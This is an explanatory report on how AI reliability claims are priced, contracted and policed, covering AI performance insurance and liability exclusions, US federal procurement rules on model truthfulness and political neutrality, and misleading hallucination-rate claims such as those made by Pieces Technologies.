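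Say the vendor owes the bank €500,000 for each failed quarter. The insurer's expected cost depends heavily on the true rate:

| True detection rate | Chance of falling below 98% | Expected payout per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 8% | €40,000 |
| 98.0% | 44% | €220,000 |
| 97.5% | 82% | €410,000 |

The insurer has to estimate the true catch rate from past results. If the vendor's records show 985 catches in 1,000 frauds, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 97.5% to 99.1%. The expected payout is close to zero at the top of that range and about €410,000 at the bottom. The insurer therefore needs far more than a thousand past cases to set this price, although a thousand would be plenty for a brochure.

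The count also leaves out frauds that nobody discovers, and more data won't fix that. Suppose the detector flagged 985 frauds and customers later reported 15 that it had missed, giving a measured rate of 98.5%. If another 60 went unnoticed, it caught 985 of 1,060, or about 93%. Undiscovered frauds always make the measured rate too high, because the detector missed every one of them. The parties could estimate the gap by having investigators check a random sample of the transactions that the detector let through. The valuation guarantee has a similar weakness, since a house that doesn't sell has no final price to compare with the estimate.

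### What the threshold leaves out

A sensible guarantee of a fraud detector's catch rate also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flagged every transaction would catch every fraud but would be useless to the bank.

The threshold also counts every fraud equally. If the detector misses 21 frauds of €50 each, the vendor has breached its guarantee over a loss of €1,050. The bank could lose €10 million from ten missed frauds of €1 million each without a breach, because the detector would still have caught 99% of frauds. Payment terms can account for the size of each loss. In one of Munich Re's examples, Barker, a company that values luxury assets used as collateral for loans, pays the difference if its valuation is wrong, so it pays more for a larger mistake.

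This guarantee applies to whatever frauds occur during the policy, whereas a laboratory test on last year's frauds can't establish how well the model will handle next year's. The insurer therefore takes on some of the risk of distribution shift. Munich Re also gives the example of a loan-decision model, where the cover expressly includes losses from data drift and from changes in borrowers' behaviour.

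The Royal Gazette contrasts a missed accuracy target with a cyberattack, which other policies cover. But fraudsters adapt their methods to evade detectors, so a fall in accuracy from 98.5% to 96% could be both underperformance and the result of an attack. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to decide which policy should pay. The vendor can also advertise the 98% figure, and customers won't see how it was calculated.

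### Hallucination and drift

Other policies name kinds of failure instead of setting a figure. In spring 2025, the insurer Chaucer and the AI insurance specialist Armilla launched liability cover for hallucinations and model drift. Insurance Journal described hallucinations as "false or misleading AI outputs" and model drift as "performance degradation over time".

Researchers usually use "hallucination" more narrowly, for content that the model made up and that neither its source material nor the facts support. If a shop's chatbot copies a wrong price from the shop's website, it has not hallucinated in this sense, but its answer would still fit the insurers' description because it is false. An answer that contains only true statements but leaves out an important warning would also fit, because it is misleading.

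Researchers usually define drift by its cause. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as real-world data diverging from the training data, after which performance silently decays. Chaucer and Armilla define drift by its result, so a software update that made the fraud detector worse would count even if the frauds hadn't changed. Many researchers would also call a change in the data drift if it didn't affect accuracy, but an insurer would then have nothing to pay for.

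The wider meanings make sense in insurance, because a customer loses the same money whatever caused the decline. But degradation has to be measured against a baseline. If a policy covers drift without naming a metric and a baseline date, the claims adjuster has to choose them after the loss.

### The Verisk exclusions

Most US insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, it introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes claims such as defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work.

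The definition in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the form limited to advertising injury, covers any AI that has learned from data and is able to "create content or responses". Text, images, audio, video and code are examples, not limits. ISO uses the same words in the products form. Here is how the definition applies to some common tools:

| Tool | What it produces | Covered by the definition? |
|---|---|---|
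| Customer service chatbot | Written answers | Yes |
| Spam filter trained only to label messages | "Spam" or "not spam" | Unclear, because a label might be a "response" |
| Spam filter built on a large language model | The same labels | Probably, because the model is able to write text |
| Translation tool trained on example translations | Text in another language | Yes, read literally |

The two spam filters do the same job and could lose the same important email, but their cover would differ because of an ability that the second filter never uses. The translation tool is also awkward, because businesses were using trained translation software years before ChatGPT, and many of them wouldn't think of it as generative AI when they renewed their insurance.

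There are good arguments that exclusions for generative AI don't apply to an ordinary spam filter. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for insurance agents, contrasts generative AI with regular AI that processes data and makes decisions. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* adds that courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly and give words the meaning an ordinary person would.

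Those arguments wouldn't help against the "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for directors' and professional liability policies. Its definition of AI, which Jones Day reproduces, includes systems that infer how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it covers any trained spam filter. The wording closely follows the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Meeting that definition is only the first step under the Act, which imposes few or no duties for most such systems, whereas Berkley's exclusion removes cover for claims that arise from the use of any of them.

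### "Arising out of" and "caused by"

The exclusions can apply even if the AI didn't fail and didn't cause the harm in the usual legal sense. The leading explanation comes from *Taurus Holdings, Inc. v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company*. The gun manufacturer Taurus wanted its insurers to cover lawsuits by cities seeking the costs of gun violence, but its policies excluded harm arising out of its products. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the insurers in a decision written by Cantero (2005).

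The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, has summarised the resulting rule. "Arising out of" is broader than "caused by" and can mean growing out of something or having a connection with it. The phrase requires a causal link that is "more than a mere coincidence", but not a proximate cause, which is one close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) repeated in August that Florida gives the phrase this broad meaning even in an exclusion.

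Suppose a plumbing company's chatbot tells a customer to open the wrong valve, and the kitchen floods. The chatbot caused the damage, so either wording excludes the loss. Now suppose the chatbot correctly books a visit, and the plumber who arrives floods the kitchen. The chatbot didn't cause this flood, but the insurer could still argue that the damage arose from the booking, because without it the plumber wouldn't have been there. A court might well dismiss such a thin link as coincidence. The company would have a harder time contesting an exclusion that Policyholder Pulse reports from another insurer, Hamilton, for claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

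A more realistic dispute would involve a contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. The head of research at Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, says the exclusion could apply if that estimate contributes to a later claim (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

Courts outside Florida may be more sympathetic to policyholders. PropertyCasualty360's *"Arising out of" Means What?* (2015) cites an Illinois court that called the phrase "both broad and vague" in 1984, though another Illinois court found it unambiguous in 1995. Courts usually interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer. A Florida policyholder can't use that rule on "arising out of" but could try it on "responses".

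All of this extrapolates from cases that did not involve AI. In July 2026, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes said there was still no bellwether case on the AI exclusions (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In December, Lyons still described the coverage disputes as yet to come (*Arising Out of AI?*, 2026).

In the nearest ruling, which involves social media, a Delaware judge decided that Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children, because the suits alleged deliberate acts and its liability policies covered accidents (Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026)). An AI company sued over deliberate design choices could lose coverage on the same ground even if its policy had no AI exclusion.

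### Why exclude so much?

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover a risk at all. That is a reasonable defence, because a business would rather have liability insurance that excludes AI than none, and an insurer can't charge a fair premium for losses it has never seen. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims where there might have been one bad item.

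But the Verisk definition may not cover the vision system, because the system sorts products into good and bad, as a spam filter sorts messages. It clearly covers a tool that drafts a single letter. The definition is based on the type of technology, although the problem Lyons describes depends on how many decisions a system makes before anyone checks them.

It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A filing allows an insurer to use a form in a state, so one insurer can account for dozens of records whether it has added the exclusion to thousands of policies or to none. A month later, an article that cited the 2,369 records was headlined *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026; CGL is commercial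 general liability). That may well be true, but the count doesn't show it. Lam said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of what insurers say they will cover. They listed 55 AI threats, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

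| Code | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public materials name the threat or clearly include it | 243 (17.0%) |
| Silent | Neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 (8.9%) |
| Excluded | Public materials or filings rule it out | 91 (6.4%) |
| No position | The product doesn't address the threat, or there is too little evidence | 969 (67.8%) |

Among the 461 combinations with any position, 52.7% were affirmative. That figure depends heavily on the coding rules. The coders recorded a threat as covered if a product page named it, even if they hadn't seen the contract. General phrases such as "AI Model Error" also counted as coverage if they plausibly included the threat. A claim that appeared in only one trade press article counted as silent.

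Leung and colleagues measured the cover that insurers advertise, not what a policy would pay, and they call their affirmative count an upper bound. They also acknowledge a tension in relying on marketing, because the concern about silent cover is that marketing and contract wording can differ.

They were also cautious about the Verisk forms, recording only three threats as excluded while noting that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more. They recorded 39 for Berkley's exclusion. If the Verisk forms also excluded 39, and the extra 36 came from combinations with no position, the affirmative share would drop to about 49%. Whether advertised cover is in the majority therefore depends on how courts interpret "arising out of". The count also gives equal weight to a start-up's new product and to a form that any US insurer using ISO's wording can adopt.

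Insurers don't necessarily cover the AI failures that are reported most often. Leung and colleagues cite their companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents, which found none involving model drift, although seven products advertised cover for it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products covered it. The absence of drift incidents probably reflects gaps in public records more than the rarity of drift, because a fraud detector that slowly gets worse can cost a bank money without making the news.

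### When many clients share one model

Insurers can usually predict their total losses because one client's loss has little to do with another's. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing €1 million to an AI failure. It should expect to pay €10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that it pays more than €20 million in any given year is below 1 in 500.

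Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model and lose money only when that model fails. Each company still has a 1% chance of a loss each year, and the insurer's average payout is still €10 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and €1 billion about once a century. Premiums that cover only the average payout won't keep the insurer solvent if the model fails in the second year.

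Real portfolios lie between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one company's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' losses, the variance of the average loss across n companies is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar L)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The variance shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds clients if there is no correlation, but it never falls below ρσ² if there is any positive correlation. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard deviation for these 1,000 companies about seven times as large as it would be with no correlation.

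A single AI failure could affect many clients at once, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Leung and colleagues describe how a provider might release an update that makes its model hallucinate on certain questions, or a regulator might order the provider to withdraw the model. Either would cause a problem for every client that depends on the model. Insurers also face correlated losses from hurricanes, where they can measure the storm's strength and see which houses stood in its path, but they have no comparable scale for a faulty update.

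Leung and colleagues found no product that covered this combined risk across many clients. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, failures of upstream model providers, which they consider uninsurable. If the fraud detector's vendor had built it on another company's model, an insurer following this advice would cover the vendor's own mistakes but not the underlying model's failures. The bank would see the same missed frauds either way, and the vendor might struggle to prove which had caused them.

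Insurers that sell performance cover can limit their exposure to several clients' models failing together, but they can't eliminate it. Leung and colleagues point out that Munich Re limits its exposure under each guarantee, charges customers more as they use the model more, and requires regular reports that could help it detect several clients' models getting worse at the same time.

### Do insurers make technical claims more precise?

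There is a good argument that insurance policies should make claims about AI more precise, because an insurer loses money if it accepts a vague one. Mosaic won't cover a guarantee without historical data that compares the model's predictions with what happened. A vendor that wants cover for "98%" therefore has to define what it is counting and show its records. The AI Act has so far required less of providers for "an appropriate level" of robustness.

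In *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, the law firm Browne Jacobson expects insurers to rely more on continuous monitoring. Monitoring could show when a model's performance passed a threshold, which version was running and who approved the last change, restoring several conditions that policies now leave out. Trout and colleagues recommend using evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial" data to set prices, because AI changes too fast for claims records to keep up. They also cite the success of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity and which developed safety standards for electrical products. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the contributors also include academics and AI developers.

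There is much less evidence from AI insurance itself. Browne Jacobson writes mostly about what monitoring could or may do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) offers a method for turning an AI agent's recorded actions into the quantities an insurer needs, such as how much data the agent could delete and whether anyone could undo the damage. Its categories fitted all but one of 10,037 recorded cyber incidents. According to the paper, this tests whether the categories are complete and doesn't estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. An insurer would still need that frequency to set a premium.

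Not all insurers ask for more data. Big I reports that Testudo, a start-up selling cover for companies that use generative AI, promised not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits". A competitor that demands months of test results may lose customers to Testudo. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) places AI within a long-running debate about whether insurers reduce harm, since insured companies may take less care.

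Published claims data could help settle this, but there is very little. Bertram says that insurers already have claims experience with performance cover, though Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re doesn't publish detailed losses for its product. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that when a payment depends on a number, the insurer makes the seller define that number and back it up. Nobody has yet shown that this makes the models safer, or that insurers demand similar precision when a policy covers "hallucination" in general.

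Monitoring could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Browne Jacobson warns that insurers and policyholders may fight over gaps in the logs, or over "known issues" that the logs reveal. A company that expects its insurer to use a recorded fault against it has a reason to record less. Insurers could weaken that incentive by agreeing to keep paying claims when a company reports a fault promptly. Pilots who report their own mistakes have similar protection.

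## What happens to truthfulness and neutrality in government purchase contracts?

Since December 2025, US agencies have had to write truthfulness and political neutrality into their contracts for large language models. Researchers can measure several versions of each property, but none of the texts between the presidential order and the contract clauses sets a passing score. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed judging models with tests that sellers couldn't see. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026 but is not yet a formal regulation. The clause now requires only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, though the government can still test for bias and truthfulness.

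### Measuring truthfulness

Researchers usually test truthfulness with sets of factual questions, and the score depends on how they count a refusal to answer. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100%. TruthfulQA therefore scores informativeness separately.

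A contract that requires a "truthful" model doesn't specify whether the model should give the most right answers or the fewest false ones. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, its set of 4,326 short questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is therefore the better choice for a buyer who wants the most right answers, and the newer one for a buyer who wants the fewest false answers.

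Calibration compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so its calibration error is 10 points.

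The US rules call for models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The nearest standard measure is calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. It doesn't measure whether the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. For example, a model can be 95% sure, and correct, that historians disagree about a death toll, even though the toll itself is uncertain.

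### Measuring political even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help, written from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay against it. Another model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

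Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 28%, although their even-handedness scores differed by one point. When people graded the pairs instead, they agreed with one another in about 85% of cases. A five-point difference between two vendors may therefore depend on who does the grading. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it released the prompts and grading instructions so others could repeat the test.

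OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checks each reply for five faults, including stating a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side. A model that agreed with whoever was asking might do well on Anthropic's paired prompts, because it would treat both sides alike, but badly on OpenAI's test.

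OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so a buyer would learn little from that figure about how the model handles political ones.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

Suppose an agency gives a model 100 statements typical of the Orange Party and 100 typical of the Purple Party, and asks whether each is true. Fact-checkers have already found 30 of the Orange statements and 10 of the Purple ones to be false.

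| | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| False statements the model disputes | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| True statements the model disputes | 7 of 70 | 9 of 90 |
| All statements the model disputes | 34 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

One official tests whether the model disputes statements from both parties equally often, within five percentage points. The gap is 16 points, so the model fails. A colleague tests whether the model makes mistakes equally often for both parties. The model catches 90% of each party's false statements and wrongly disputes 10% of each party's true ones, so it passes with no gap.

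Both tests are defensible. An official who suspects the fact-checkers of bias has good reason to compare total disputes, because that comparison doesn't rely on their judgments. But a model that made no errors would do even worse on it, disputing 30 Orange statements and 10 Purple ones, a gap of 20 points. The error-rate test doesn't penalize accuracy in this way, but a model that shared the fact-checkers' mistakes would pass it.

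### From the order to the Energy Department's clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. One example it gives is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures. The worry had some basis, because Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024 over images like these.

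The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means the model is truthful when users want facts or analysis, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool and its developers do not intentionally encode partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. According to PolicyRisk's *White House Bans 'Woke AI' from Twisting Facts in Government Tools*, vendors could satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and evaluations. A slanted model could therefore comply if its maker disclosed the slant.

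In December, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04. The memo repeats both principles and adds no test of its own. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guidance, and a way for users to report violations. They may also request the vendor's bias evaluations, and the memo suggests prompt pairs on political topics as one method. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes the guidance as more like the treatment of a high-risk contract than like the order.

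The order gives an example about pictures, but the memo applies to models that produce natural-language responses. Agencies need to use it for image generators only "where practicable".

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, attaches a clause that redefines both principles. Truth-seeking now means that a system is "oriented toward" factual and accurate outputs, with documented limitations. The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote such outputs, and must take reasonable corrective measures if the government reports repeated errors. This is more realistic than promising truthfulness, but a contractor could keep the promise even if its model gave many wrong answers.

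The department changed neutrality from a rule about developers' intentions into one about the system's behaviour, which is much easier to test. By default, the system may not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. But "viewpoint" is broad enough to include the belief that the Moon landings were fake, which a truth-seeking model has to disfavour.

The contractor must run bias tests, with prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance every year. The clause calls the tests "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who chooses them. It sets no passing score, but individual contracts may, because the letter tells officers to put minimum accuracy thresholds in their requests for bids. The clause doesn't apply to the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

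### Is GSA's clause final?

GSA's clause is in force, but it is not yet a formal regulation. GSA published a first draft in March 2026, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and a second in June, in a notice inviting comments titled *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). In late September it issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before amending them. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley calls the language final in its alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but expects that rulemaking to follow.

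| Text | What the vendor owes | Test | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | A truthful and neutral model | None named | Cost of removing the model, after a chance to correct it |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Compliance with both principles, plus documents | The vendor's own, if the agency requests results | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Reasonable processes for accuracy; no systematic political favour | The contractor's, with government approval | Withheld payment, suspension or termination, after a chance to correct |
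| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | The government's undisclosed benchmarks | Suspension; removal costs with no cap |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | To "ensure" both principles | The same, with the basis disclosed after an adverse finding | Suspension; capped removal costs, after written notice |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | The government's automated assessments | Suspension at any time; removal costs up to 25% of the order |

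GSA made the duty stricter in June before relaxing it later. It deleted the phrase "commercial efforts", and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) warned in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a contractor could then no longer use its AI provider's commercial practices as an excuse. In June, GSA also deleted diversity, equity and inclusion, which the March draft had given as an example of "ideological dogmas".

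The October clause no longer requires a model to be truthful or neutral, but the government may still assess it for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Contractors must also document, on request, how they test for "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA has cut the list of those principles from the clause. Contractors will have to look them up in the executive order instead.

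### A test the seller can't see

Under the March draft, the government could run its own benchmarks at any time without having to disclose the questions or methods. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well without making it any less biased on other questions.

If GSA told the vendor of the Orange and Purple model only that the model had failed for bias, the vendor wouldn't know whether the test compared total disputes or error rates. To pass a test of total disputes, the vendor might have to let more false Orange statements stand, which would make the model fail a test of error rates. The vendor also couldn't check whether the grader had made a mistake or the sample was too small. It might then guess what the current administration would like to read.

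Repeated testing makes this worse. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each time, and the government tests it monthly. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$$

With four separate measures each month, the probability of at least one bad result by chance rises to about 91%. A vendor that can't see how many tests the government ran can't tell whether a bad result reflects a real fault or chance.

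In June, GSA agreed to disclose enough for a contractor to understand an adverse finding and correct the problem, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That would help the contractor only after its model had failed. GSA could instead publish the definition of bias, the scoring rule, the tolerance and some sample questions in advance, and keep only the actual test questions secret, much as examination boards publish past papers.

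GSA handled other conditions well. The March draft applied the benchmarks to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the results would have described the product officials use. Contractors also had to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Those terms let a buyer check whether earlier results still hold.

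### What the critics wanted and what GSA changed

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other advocacy groups urged GSA to drop the unbiased AI principles. They called the provision technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, since officials who apply undefined terms with their own benchmarks can decide almost freely who complies. An article in Lawfare overstated the case by claiming that language models have no mechanism for determining factuality. GPT-5-thinking-mini avoided many false answers by declining questions, which it could not have done so effectively without some indication of which answers were doubtful.

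Contractors objected more to the liability. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that no available model can guarantee truthful answers and that neutrality, as drafted, was subjective and untestable. Many contractors build products on other companies' models. They can change a model's instructions but not its training, so they could owe removal costs for a fault they could not fix. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

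The Coalition had proposed a duty of commercially reasonable efforts, and GSA adopted something close to it. The Coalition had also asked for objective, testable criteria for neutrality, or a reference to an established evaluation framework, but GSA removed the neutrality duty instead of defining it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of EPIC's partners, accepted that the government should test for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

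The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems, while the October clause allows suspension at any time. A vendor that made reasonable efforts could therefore avoid removal costs and still lose the work after failing a test it had never seen. If GSA claims to have measured bias, it should be able to explain what it measured, even though it could fairly argue that any customer may stop using a product it doesn't trust.

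### "Any lawful use"

Another claim about reliability became a contract term in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds.

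The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Its policy already requires testing of autonomous weapons and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the Pentagon can change that policy, and a use can be lawful even if the model is too unreliable for it. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about where Claude fails. However, Amodei's statement didn't give an error rate or a test for when models would be reliable enough, so in a contract, his claim about today's systems became a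 ban with no end date. A term that allowed the use once a system had passed an agreed test would have matched his claim better, though both sides might have rejected it.

GSA's March draft, published a week after the President's order, would have brought similar language to other agencies. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, which could have included its safety rules. GSA removed both provisions in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes the new licence as "strictly limited" to the purposes and scope of work in the contract.

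### A contract with a space for the metric

The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for public bodies buying AI make it harder to sign a contract without choosing a test. In the version for high-risk systems, the buyer and supplier describe the required level of accuracy and the metrics for it in an annex. A hospital buying an X-ray classifier might write "finds at least 92% of tuberculosis cases on images from both of our scanners". A blank in the annex is easier to notice than a vague word, but a careless buyer can still fill it in badly. The clauses also follow the AI Act, so they repeat its open wording on robustness.

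The EU clauses have no rule on political neutrality, but a US agency could use the same kind of annex to set one. It could attach a sample of the statements, specify that it will compare error rates, and allow a difference of up to five points. The vendor of the Orange and Purple model might still think that was the wrong test, but it would know what the test was before signing the contract.

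## When does a safety measurement become a misleading sales claim?

A seller can break US consumer law by advertising a safety figure that it can't support, or one that is true only under conditions the advertisement leaves out. Texas challenged a medical AI company over its "severe hallucination rate" in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has acted on claims about text detectors, face recognition and weapon scanners. Similar rules protect investors. But these rules work best against claims that someone can check, so a company can often lower its legal risk by replacing a specific number with a vague boast.

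### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patient records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product when the state investigated (Texas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, 2024). The state concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. Its announcement gave no corrected rate.

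The company had published a much higher rate a year earlier. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries, with a severe hallucination rate of "<.001" in the headline points and "less than 0.1%" in the text. The two figures agree if .001 is a fraction, since one in a thousand is 0.1%. Its later advertising gave the "critical hallucination rate" as "<.001%", with a percent sign, which means less than one in 100,000. The product may have improved a hundredfold, and the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. But a hospital couldn't tell from the figures alone whether the software had improved or the percent sign was a mistake.

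To check either figure, a hospital would need to know what counts as severe, what the company counted, how it looked for errors and how many cases it examined.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, answered all four questions for a different product. They generated 450 notes from recorded consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, 84 of them major.

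Those counts support several quite different rates:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Sentences with any hallucination | 1.47% |
| Sentences with a major hallucination | 0.65% |
| Sentences with a major hallucination per 100 notes | 18.7 |

A seller would prefer to quote 0.65%, while a doctor who reads whole notes would care more about the 18.7 figure. None of these rates includes omissions, so a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still count as free of hallucinations. The notes left out 286 transcript sentences that the doctors rated as major, over three times the number of major hallucinations. The tests used an early-2024 model and included some prompts that did badly, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but anyone reporting error rates today still has the same choice of what to count.

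How a company looks for errors can also change the rate. At Pieces, according to D Magazine, a second AI flagged questionable summaries and sent them to the company's own doctors, and the patient's doctor could edit the summary before using it. If Pieces counted only the errors it found this way, it would have missed any that neither the second AI nor the hospital staff noticed. It could also have counted errors either before or after its doctors corrected them. A rate measured after correction describes the software and the doctors together, which is fine if the buyer knows that the doctors are part of it. The magazine reported that just 0.1 percent of the summaries had errors, dropping the word "severe" and making the claim far stronger.

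### Three divided by the number of cases

Suppose a company checks n summaries and finds no severe errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

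| Summaries checked, no severe errors | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 10 per 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 |

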